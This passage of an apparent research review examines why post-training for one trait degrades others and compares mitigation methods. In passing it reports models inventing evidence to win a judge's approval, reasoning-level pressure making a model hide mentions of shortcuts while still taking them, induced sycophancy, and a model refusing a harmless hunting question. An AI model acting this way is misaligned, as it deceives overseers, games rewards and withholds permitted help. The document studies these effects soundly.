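Ma and colleagues' remedy is more convincing than their proof. In DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then states its confidence. The reward for correctness affects only the updates for the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward determines the updates for the stated confidence.

The confidence target is halfway between the result of that attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of all eight attempts at the question. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy than using the attempt's result alone.

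Averaged over the five mathematics tests, the untrained model had an ECE of 0.435. Ordinary training lowered it to 0.372, and DCPO lowered it to 0.128, an improvement of 0.244 over ordinary training. Accuracy was similar, at 60.8 percent with DCPO and 60.4 percent with ordinary training.

RLCR reached almost the same ECE, 0.139, with 56.5 percent accuracy. That accuracy is 3.9 points below ordinary training, but only 0.9 points below it when the ordinary model was also asked to state its confidence. The loss was concentrated on hard problems. With matching prompts, RLCR scored 2 points higher than ordinary training on MATH-500 and 7 points lower on AIME24.

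RLCR's reward formula may explain this. A model that answers correctly with probability p and reports p as its confidence receives an average reward of p². Improving from 10 to 20 percent accuracy on a hard problem adds only 0.03 to the reward, compared with 0.10 under ordinary RLVR, while improving from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would offset at least part of this difference.

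When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and ECE rose to 0.258. This is good evidence that separation helps, but it doesn't show that the gradient argument is right, because separate rewards also prevent a badly chosen confidence from counting against good reasoning. That would help even if the two goals never conflicted.

### Teaching a model to use low numbers

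Wang and colleagues found a different obstacle. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their answers, and were often just as confident when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never states low confidence rarely learns when to do so. After RLCR, their model's accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

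Their method, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between its own result and the model's success rate on that question. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for every confidence level. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it can learn to assign lower confidence to wrong answers without learning the reasoning that led to them.

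| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 |

RLCR matches or beats ordinary RLVR in every column. It also shows no loss of accuracy here, although Ma and colleagues found one with the same starting model. The two groups used different training set-ups and tests, so the earlier loss probably came more from details of that experiment than from a general trade-off. DCPO's advantage over RLCR is small and reverses on the other tasks.

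CalibSFT followed by RLCR beats the untrained model in every column, though part of its accuracy gain may come from the additional training on correct solutions. Its ECE of 0.182 is still high. If all of that error is overconfidence, its average confidence is about 64 percent, while its accuracy is 46 percent.

### Tests that reward guessing

A developer who fixes these problems gains little on most leaderboards. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

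"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right would lose 1 point on average by answering, and one with a 95 percent chance would gain 0.5. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

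Stating the threshold in the question matters because it lets a single model adjust and do best under every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train a model on the revised tests. Their argument also explains guessing better than it explains false certainty. A model could answer every question, and a test that checks only the answers would give it the same score whether it expressed full confidence or only 10 percent confidence in them.

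## Why training one trait lowers another

A reward that ignores calibration can leave a model overconfident, but rewards can't be the whole reason that traits degrade. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models became less accurate after SFT, which uses no reward. Four explanations cover most of the losses described so far:

- **Shared directions:** the two traits overlap inside the model, so changing one changes the other.
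- **Forgetting:** new training overwrites old skills, whatever the training is for.
- **Incomplete rewards:** the reward doesn't count the second trait, so training sacrifices it wherever that raises the reward.
- **Associations in human writing:** the traits occur together in the text the model learned from, as when kind people soften hard truths.

Several of these can be true of the same training run.

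### Shared directions

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A trait often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. For example, shifting the activations along one direction can make a model refuse more, and reversing the shift can make it refuse less. If the direction for safety points partly against the direction for reasoning, moving the model toward safety also makes it worse at reasoning.

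Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turns this idea into a formula. It assumes that each trait has a fixed direction, that a change affects a trait in proportion to how far it moves along that direction, and that training can move the activations by at most a distance B, which stands in for the KL penalty. If the directions for safety and capability are at an angle α, the largest safety gain for a given change in capability is

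$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

The table shows three points on this curve for two angles, with B set to 1.

| Choice | Safety, 120° | Capability, 120° | Safety, 60° | Capability, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safety gain | +1.00 | −0.50 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Capability held fixed | +0.87 | 0 | +0.87 | 0 |
| Equal gains | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +0.87 |

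When the directions that most improve safety and capability are 120° apart, the update with the largest safety gain raises safety by 1 and lowers capability by 0.5. An update that raises safety by 0.87 can leave capability unchanged, and one that balances the two traits more evenly improves both. At 60°, the update with the largest safety gain also raises capability by 0.5. Every gain in one trait requires an equal loss in the other only at 180°.

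Young defines the "alignment tax rate" as the squared overlap between the safety direction and the capabilities. With a single capability at angle α to the safety direction, this is cos² α, which is 0.25 at both 120° and 60°. The rate correctly gives the safety gain available while capability stays fixed (0.87 in both cases). But squaring removes the minus sign, so the rate is the same whether safety training lowers the capability (120°) or raises it (60°).

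The paper itself has this problem. At an angle of 0°, the formula reduces to Δ_S = Δ_C, so the traits rise together, yet Young describes this angle as an unavoidable trade-off. The worst case is 180°, where the tax rate is also 1.

Young also predicts how the tax rate τ changes with a model's width d, the number of activations per token:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d).$$

R(d) comes from crowding. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features have to overlap slightly. If their directions are random, R(d) is about the number of unrelated capabilities divided by d. With 40 such capabilities, it would be 0.01 at a width of 4,000 and 0.0025 at 16,000. (It wouldn't shrink if the number of capabilities grew as fast as the width.)

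The other part, τ₀, comes from the data and tasks, so widening the model doesn't remove it. Young's example is persuasive and manipulative writing, which both require modeling the reader's beliefs and anticipating objections.

Researchers could test this by measuring the tax rate for one task across models of different widths. If the rate keeps falling toward zero as models get wider, the overlap was due to crowding. If it levels off above zero, some of the overlap is intrinsic. Young reports no experiments and leaves this test to future work. The theory fits several earlier results, but Young acknowledges that any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them too.

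### Do overlapping directions predict side effects?

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested a similar idea using steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters unchanged. Raj calculated directions for seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then steered each model along one direction and measured the other six behaviors.

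Across 1,176 measurements, the overlap between two directions weakly predicted the side effect (rank correlation 0.29). When Raj ignored the signs of the overlap and the side effect, the correlation fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Squaring unsigned overlaps doesn't change their ranking, so a tax rate for each pair would have predicted the size of the side effect equally badly.

The overlap therefore helps predict whether a side effect will be positive or negative, but is almost no help in predicting its size. Side effects also varied with depth in the network, averaging 0.036 (on a probability scale from 0 to 1) when Raj steered about 42 percent of the way through the layers, and 0.016 or less at the other depths tested.

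Steering also damaged general skills in ways that angles may not explain. Raj chose settings meant to keep losses on three standard tests within 3 points, but accuracy on school mathematics still fell by an average of 10 points. That test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear fall. Damage to ordinary text prediction closely followed steering strength (rank correlation 0.82), which suggests that large changes to the activations do some harm whichever of many directions they take.

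The conflict may be avoidable even where directions overlap. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) removed the part of a steering direction that weakened refusals and kept most of the direction's intended effect.

Long training runs may also depart from Young's straight-line picture. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theory in which curvature makes the early loss of alignment grow at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the length of a short run would multiply that minimum loss by 16, so anyone predicting the damage from angles measured before training could badly underestimate it.

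Shared directions are a poor explanation for a particular loss if the measured overlap has the wrong sign, or if removing the overlap leaves the loss unchanged. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues removed the part of each safety update that overlapped with updates for general skills, and got a better balance between safety and other abilities. This result supports shared directions as an explanation, but it also fits forgetting, which is how they interpret much of the loss.

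### Forgetting

A model stores all its skills in the same parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning measures errors only on the new examples, so an update that improves those answers can damage an older skill without affecting the training score.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model of 2 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add numbers and keep only the last three digits. Training on each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When the researchers mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself, it kept all its skills.

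Llama 3.2 1B, a small post-trained model, similarly lost accuracy on science and general knowledge when it was trained to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Penalizing changes in its predictions on text it had generated earlier prevented almost all of the loss. Verilog doesn't obviously conflict with general knowledge, so forgetting is the most natural explanation.

If forgetting is the cause, the purpose of the new data shouldn't matter much. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained models on legal data, then repeated the experiment with the same amount of general instruction data. The general data damaged some abilities more than the legal data did, and others less. Similarly, in Shi and colleagues' control for warmth, training on conversations with an unchanged tone did about as much damage as training on warm ones.

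The training method matters much more. In a comparison under matched conditions, SFT lowered Thede and colleagues' scores by an average of 12.66 percent relative to the original model, and DPO by only 2.71 percent. (These averages include changes such as shorter answers, so they don't measure only lost skills.)

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's answers on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. This suggests why training one trait can lower another. It would also explain why rewriting refusal examples in a model's own words prevented much of the loss in reasoning.

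Training can damage abilities unrelated to the ones the developer tests. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on a test of broad knowledge but 16.4 percent lower on multilingual tests.

A model can score lower after training and still have the skill. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes a study in which fine-tuning distorted how the model inferred which task it was given, but did not remove the underlying ability. InstructGPT's SFT version may be a case of this, since its DROP score fell only when the prompt had no worked examples.

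Forgetting alone doesn't fully explain why warm training lowers accuracy, because Qwen 32B lost far more accuracy after warm training than after cold training on the same conversations. Forgetting could explain that difference only if warm training changed the model much more than cold training did.

### When a model runs out of room

Forgetting can turn into a trade-off when a model has little capacity left. Marek and colleagues trained two small English models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. The model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost more English the more Spanish it learned.

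*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pre-training improved a 1-billion-parameter OLMo base model but eventually made its fine-tuned versions worse. The paper attributes this to greater sensitivity, meaning the same parameter change does more damage after longer pre-training. Either a lack of spare capacity or greater sensitivity could make a heavily trained small model fragile.

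### Do larger models lose less?

If crowding or limited capacity causes the losses, larger models should lose less, and some studies support this. Marek and colleagues found that, among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot much less than a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on about 54 million sentences instead of 100,000 made forgetting worse at every size.

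Other results conflict with this. *RL's Razor* compared Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters trained with SFT to answer science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but lost as much of them as the smaller models did for the same gain on the new task. Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between size and loss in seven models with up to 80 billion parameters. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites an earlier study in which larger models forgot more.

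Marek and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they pre-trained their own models and could match them on starting loss. Released models differ in training data and recipe as well as size. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to spare capacity.

This evidence suggests that size helps when it gives a model more spare capacity, but a developer can't rely on a larger model to avoid the loss. The comparisons measured test scores rather than internal overlap, so they don't directly test Young's prediction.

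### Incomplete rewards

A reward can lower a trait that it doesn't measure. The simple model of reinforcement learning from the previous section, in which answers with above-average rewards become more common, shows when this happens. If z is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, the share of accurate answers changes at the rate

$$\text{Cov}(z, r) = p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{accurate}} - \bar r_{\text{inaccurate}}),$$

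where p is the current share of accurate answers and the last two symbols are average rewards. Suppose half of the answers are accurate, and that accurate answers earn 0.4 on average and inaccurate ones 0.6. The rate is 0.25 × −0.2, or −0.05, so accuracy starts to fall. If both earned 0.5, it would stay the same.

In this model, a reward that ignores accuracy is therefore not enough to reduce it. Inaccurate answers must also receive more reward than accurate ones, as they could in the courtroom game when inventing evidence helped a model persuade the judge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

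This explanation predicts that the loss will grow with further training as long as sacrificing the trait raises the reward, and that it will shrink if the reward also measures the trait. The reward has to measure the trait itself, not just a visible sign of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on the model's written reasoning made it mention shortcuts much less often without reducing the signs that it was using them.

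SFT can have a similar effect if developers choose the examples by a score, as El and Zou did when they trained models on winning sales pitches. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't choose their warm examples for winning approval, so incomplete rewards probably don't explain that result. The explanation would also fail for a reinforcement learning run if accuracy fell just as far after researchers equalized the average rewards for accurate and inaccurate answers.

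### Associations in human writing

A pre-trained model can imitate the many kinds of writers it learned from. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes alignment training as selecting a default assistant persona from those the model can already simulate. Training a model to be warm might then make it act like a warm person in other ways, such as being reluctant to contradict people, even if every training example is accurate.

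There is good evidence that a persona trained on one topic carries over to others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on one subject to be evil, sycophantic or prone to confident fabrication, then tested them on other subjects, such as health, careers and car maintenance. The traits appeared there too, although the evil character was weaker.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that this spread often follows a regular pattern. If researchers convert a behavior's rates inside and outside the training topic to positions on a bell curve and plot one against the other, the points fall close to a straight line. Suppose, for example, that the behavior is always one standard deviation weaker outside the topic. A rate of 50 percent on the training topic would then mean about 16 percent elsewhere, and 84 percent would mean about 50 percent.

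These experiments show the same trait appearing in new contexts. If associations in human writing explain degradation, training one trait must also bring out a different one, and the evidence for that is less direct. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made 12.1 points more errors than the original models when users expressed an emotion along with a false belief, compared with 6.8 points more on the unmodified questions. A kind person might be most tempted to soften the truth when someone is both emotional and mistaken. But sadness alone didn't increase the accuracy loss in every model.

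The warm prompt that lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy is stronger evidence, because neither forgetting nor a new reward can explain that loss. But the same prompt didn't lower Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions, so the association doesn't seem equally strong in every model.

People can easily think of a human association that fits a result once they have seen it, so a proper test has to change the text the model learns from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows that this is feasible. Adding synthetic documents to the pre-training data changed the model's later alignment and only marginally affected its general capabilities.

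Researchers could test whether warmth training lowers accuracy because models learn in pre-training to associate warmth with avoiding hard truths. They could pre-train two otherwise identical models, giving one many extra stories in which kind people tell hard truths and the other extra stories of the same length and quality without that pattern. If both models lost the same amount of accuracy after identical warmth training, that would be evidence against this explanation.

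This explanation is compatible with the one based on shared directions. Young attributes τ₀ partly to what occurs together in the data, so associations in human writing may be one reason two directions overlap. If so, different pre-training text could reduce some of the tax that Young calls irreducible.

### Controls that separate the explanations

A single training run can combine all four causes. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a chatbot more popular. Users may reward confident mistakes, the training may overwrite some factual knowledge, and a friendlier persona may correct people less often. The model's directions for friendliness and accuracy may also overlap. If all four happen, comparing scores from before and after training won't show how much each contributed.

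Each control below targets one cause. Steering, for example, involves no new training data or reward, so if steering toward one trait lowers another, the cause can't be forgetting or an incomplete reward.

| Explanation | Control experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | Steer the model toward the target trait without training it, with and without the part of the direction that overlaps the second trait | The second trait falls only when the overlapping part is included |
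| Forgetting | Train on the same amount of similar data that doesn't promote the target trait | The second trait falls about as much |
| Incomplete rewards | Repeat the reinforcement learning with equal average rewards for answers that have the second trait and answers that lack it | The second trait stops falling |
| Associations in human writing | Add pre-training text in which the two traits occur together, then repeat the same post-training | The second trait falls less |

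## Training methods that reduce the loss

Developers can limit an unwanted loss by averaging the trained model's weights with those of its earlier version, restricting the updates during training, choosing the data more carefully, or training for several traits at once. Many papers on these methods report almost no remaining loss, which is often true of the skills the researchers chose to protect, but other skills can keep getting worse.

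### Averaging the weights from before and after

The cheapest remedy undoes part of the training. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters (also called weights) before a training run and θ for those after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

With α at 0.5, a weight that training moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. Changing α requires no further training, so a developer can try many values after a single run.

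*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties for changing the weights, and LoRA, which trains only added parameters. The methods were tested on a 3-billion-parameter model that had lost reading and translation ability during RLHF. Every method recovered some of the lost ability and gave up some of the reward, but averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Averaging also beat mixing in pre-training text on two of three benchmarks, even when the mix had up to four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data.

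Averaging only the lowest third of the network's layers raised both the reward and the test scores, so Lin and colleagues gave each third its own α. With an average α of 0.2, this raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 percent and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. It is surprising that the win rate didn't fall, because under their formula an α of 0.2 means the original weights make up 80 percent of the average. They acknowledge that some of the loss in other abilities remained.

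Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, later applied averaging to calibration by merging pre-trained models with their post-trained versions. On GPQA, the science test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 percent before post-training and 29.1 percent after it, while a merge with 70 percent of the weight on the post-trained version scored 33.0 percent. The merge's expected calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model. For the two largest Gemma 3 models, the best merge scored more than 4 points higher than the post-trained version on a harder variant of MMLU.

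A merged model can outperform both of the models it combines, but as Hu and colleagues gave the pre-trained model more weight, the merged model followed instructions less well and its answers became more toxic. The best mix also differed between tests, so a developer who has to release one model will get somewhat less than the best result on each.

Sun and colleagues compared averaging with their own method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on safety data with SFT and measured its safety on harmful requests (StrongReject), instruction-following (IFEval), factual recall (SimpleQA) and robustness to deliberately altered text (AdvGLUE). Higher is better in every column, and the last row shows their method.

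| Version | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.83 | 64.33 | 3.33 | 77.55 |
| SFT | 90.48 | 57.30 | 0.79 | 69.48 |
| SFT, weights averaged | 66.65 | 61.74 | 2.24 | 73.82 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.54 | 51.39 | 0.67 | 69.78 |
| SFT with general data mixed in | 70.38 | 53.42 | 3.47 | 75.35 |
| SFT with gradient projection | 87.37 | 63.03 | 3.61 | 69.72 |

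Averaging kept 48 percent of the safety gain and recovered between 54 and 63 percent of the loss on the other three tests. This is only slightly better than a linear trade-off between the two models' scores, which would have recovered 52 percent. Averaging is still useful when nobody knows which skills need protecting, because it recovered part of every loss in the table.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

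Gradient projection changes each training step instead of the finished model. We can picture each version of the model as a point on a map, where moving east improves mathematics, moving west worsens it, and moving north or south has no effect on it. A training step on the safety data would move the model 3 units west and 4 units north. Projection removes the westward part, so the model moves only 4 units north. Its mathematics stays the same and it still becomes safer, but each unit of movement improves safety only 80 percent as much as in the original direction.

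In symbols, if g is the proposed update and u is an arrow of length 1 pointing east, the corrected update is

$$\tilde g = g - (g\cdot u)\,u.$$

Here g is (−3, 4) and u is (1, 0), so g · u is −3 and the corrected update is (0, 4). The rule would also remove an eastward part, so the model would lose any improvement in mathematics that the safety data might have brought.

Suppose coding improves toward the south. The corrected step goes north, so it makes coding worse. The rule doesn't prevent this because coding has no arrow of its own. Adding one would protect coding, but on a flat map it would leave no direction for the step to take. A real model has billions of dimensions, so many more directions remain, but each independent arrow still removes one that safety training could have used.

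Sun and colleagues' method, OGPSA, works this way. It estimates the gradients from up to 200 general examples per skill and recalculates them during training, since they are accurate only near the model's current weights. When the researchers calculated the gradients only once, DPO safety training lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.50, about as low as with no protection.

They also varied which skills had an arrow. The figures below come from DPO training on the same Qwen model. The last column is a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

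| Protected skills | SimpleQA | IFEval | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 63.22 | 87.52 |
| Helpfulness | 1.94 | 62.48 | 88.74 |
| Truthfulness | 3.17 | 61.74 | 87.54 |
| Both, with separate arrows | 3.35 | 63.40 | 90.68 |

Protecting helpfulness barely helped factual recall, and protecting truthfulness didn't help instruction-following. The same limit appeared with SFT, where projection recovered most of the lost instruction-following and all of the lost factual recall but barely changed the AdvGLUE score (69.72 with projection, 69.48 without).

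Projection also slowed training, but less than mixing in general data did. Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect skills at the level of individual layers. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying its input by a matrix of weights W. Their method, NSPO, runs 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and collects the inputs to each layer in a matrix K. It then allows only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0, so that

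$$(W+\Delta)K = WK.$$

For example, if every protected input had a zero in its second position, training could freely change the weights that multiply that position without changing the outputs for those inputs. Changes that meet this condition lie in the null space.

Real inputs usually use every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues treat directions that the examples barely use as free to change. Protection is therefore approximate even for the chosen examples, and it extends to other text only if that text uses the same directions.

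Reinforcement learning for safety with NSPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 13.8 to 0.5 percent. The model's score on school mathematics was 81.7 before training and 82.0 after. Each training step took about 8 percent longer than with no constraint, but less time than with the usual KL penalty.

The trade-off remained. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety declined. Protecting more examples uses more directions, which leaves fewer for the safety updates.

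### Choosing the data

A developer can also leave out the examples that do the most damage. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, score each pair of answers used in DPO on three kinds of risk:

- The original model already strongly prefers one of the answers. If it prefers the better one, there is little to learn, and if it prefers the worse one, reversing that takes a large change.
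- The answers differ a lot in length, so the training signal reflects length more than quality.
- The text shares much of its vocabulary with general material, such as mathematics problems, whose skills the developer wants to keep.

Their method, BALIGN, adds the scores and trains on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest total. The table shows its results for Llama 3.1 8B on Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data. General ability is the average score on five tests, and alignment is the share of new pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

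| Training data | General ability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.86 | 45.25 |
| All pairs | 71.44 | 53.92 |
| Random 5 percent | 75.78 | 52.25 |
| Selected 5 percent | 75.93 | 56.07 |

Most of the protection came from training on less data, since training on a random 5 percent avoided four-fifths of the loss in general ability. Selecting the data carefully added almost nothing to general ability, but it raised alignment by nearly 4 points over the random sample.

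In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues divided a preference dataset into fifths by each score and trained on one fifth at a time. Training on the fifth with the weakest prior preferences lowered general ability by 0.08 points, and training on the fifth with the highest risk lowered it by 3.48. The results for vocabulary didn't match their theory. Pairs whose vocabulary resembled general material taught the model less about human preferences but caused no more forgetting than the others.

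Selection takes little compute, at most one pass of the original model over the data. But the alignment measure compares probabilities for existing answers, so it doesn't measure how well the trained model writes its own answers.

Adding general data, the older approach, has had mixed results. It almost completely restored one of InstructGPT's reading scores. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, adding 10,000 general examples restored factual recall but erased 44 percent of the safety gain and left instruction-following worse than SFT alone did.

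In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven existing methods for the reverse problem of teaching a model a new skill without losing its alignment. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model misbehave on other topics too. They tried to confine the bad behavior to medicine using about 300 examples of good behavior on other subjects.

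Simply mixing in those examples slightly reduced good behavior outside medicine. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The best trade-offs between good behavior and medical learning came from DPO on aligned and misaligned answers, and from a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on the 300 examples.

Niu and colleagues found that a KL penalty severely weakened safety training. This is compatible with Azarbal and colleagues' result because the two penalties applied to different text. Niu and colleagues' penalty limited change on the prompts where they wanted the model to behave differently, while Azarbal and colleagues' applied to examples where its behavior was supposed to stay the same.

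In their other experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on a type of arithmetic problem. Whenever users in the data proposed an answer, it was correct, so the model learned to agree and began confirming wrong answers as well. Gradient projection gave the best single result, although the error bars were wide even with six runs. Protective examples prevented sycophancy on these problems only when they corrected wrong answers to the same type of problem, and examples from more distant topics, such as capital cities, did not help.

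### Training for several objectives

The methods described so far protect old skills while training something new. When a developer wants to raise two traits together, the standard approach is to train a separate model for each weighting of the two rewards. Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness with eleven weightings, which took 102 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

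*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed a shortcut in which the developer trains one specialist model per trait, then averages their weights in the desired proportions, such as 70 percent of the harmless specialist and 30 percent of the helpful one. This took 18.5 GPU hours in Lee and colleagues' comparison. But the averaged models are not trained themselves, so their quality depends on how well the specialists' weights combine.

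Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, trains a single model to follow the weighting given in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, it concentrates on the weightings that currently earn the lowest reward. Training took 9 GPU hours, about the same as one of the eleven separate runs, and MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of traits they reported.

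In one example, the model was asked which animals one can hunt for fun. It listed deer, ducks and others when the prompt put all the weight on helpfulness. It added advice about licenses and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness, although the question is harmless in most places. The method evidently offers a choice between traits as the reward models define them, including any over-refusal they reward.

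MAESTRO also kept its lead when Lee and colleagues scored the answers with reward models they hadn't used in training. This check was useful because another single-model method did well on the original scorers but scored very poorly on the new ones. However, MAESTRO trains on weighted sums, so its objective doesn't specifically favor versions where the frontier curves inward, which a Chebyshev rule can find.

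Chen and colleagues address conflicts between the updates for different objectives, using pairs of answers and no reward models. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted sum of the updates and looks nearby for a direction that does more for whichever objective is improving least. This correction can give an objective more weight than the user chose, so RACO caps it at the user's weight. For example, if a user gives summary quality a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, the correction might put a weight of 0.7 on brevity, which RACO would reduce to 0.2.

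The test of RACO used 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60 percent of the pairs, the better summary was longer, so the objectives of quality and brevity favored different summaries. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods tested improved Llama 3.1 8B's preference for better summaries, but only RACO also improved its preference for shorter ones.

The results for safety were less consistent. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two rival methods, and RACO's win rate ranged from 43 to 79 percent across comparisons. RACO also requires a separate update for each objective at every step and a separate run for each weighting of the objectives.

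Chen and colleagues prove that RACO approaches a point where no small change improves every objective. Ordinary training on a weighted sum approaches the same kind of point, so the proof is no reason to expect a better frontier from RACO. The evidence for an advantage therefore comes from the experiments.

### How far to trust "no cost"

In the abstract of the conference version, Niu and colleagues describe NSPO as improving safety "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks". Their Qwen results fit that description well, but on Llama 3 8B the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 96.2 to 93.2 percent, and scores on two difficult knowledge and mathematics tests fell by 0.7 points each. None of the 14 benchmarks in their main results measures over-refusal, one of the most likely side effects of safety training.

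Some of the methods NSPO was compared with were also easy to beat. Safe RLHF, for example, raised Llama's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5 to 41.3 percent. The strongest rival, BFPO, did better than NSPO on six of the seven general tests for Llama, while NSPO did better on six of the seven safety tests.

An average can make an improvement look broader than it is. Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised Qwen's average gain from 34.0 to 42.7 percent when they ran SFT followed by DPO. They calculate the gain as the average percentage change from the original model's scores on ten tests. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 points of the increase. Its score rose from 0.53 to 3.03, which is only 2.5 more correct answers per 100 questions, but that rise equals 75 percent of the original score of 3.33. The 12-point recovery in instruction-following matters more to most users but adds less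 than 2 points to the average.

Independent evidence on these methods is scarce. Sun and colleagues tested weight averaging, LoRA and data mixing, and Lee and colleagues tested rewarded soups, but both groups were promoting alternatives to the methods they tested. Neither of the two projection papers compares its method with the other's. Azarbal and colleagues came closest to a neutral comparison, and they still found a consistent trade-off between the new skill and alignment.

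Several of these methods mainly help a developer choose a point on a trade-off frontier by changing α in a weighted average, the strength of a KL penalty, or the number of examples that NSPO protects. Rewarded soups and MAESTRO let the developer make this choice with much less compute, and MAESTRO's frontier was sometimes better than that of the separate runs.

Other results are better evidence that the trade-off frontier itself moved. A Llama model trained on the pairs BALIGN selected beat the one trained on all the data in both general ability and alignment. Some of Hu and colleagues' merged models were more accurate than either parent and much better calibrated than the post-trained parent. Rewriting refusals in the model's own words and using a separate reward for confidence each recovered most of a loss while giving up little of the target trait. OGPSA improved the balance between safety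 and the skills it protected, but plain weight averaging did better on AdvGLUE, which OGPSA didn't protect.

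## How to measure a frontier between traits

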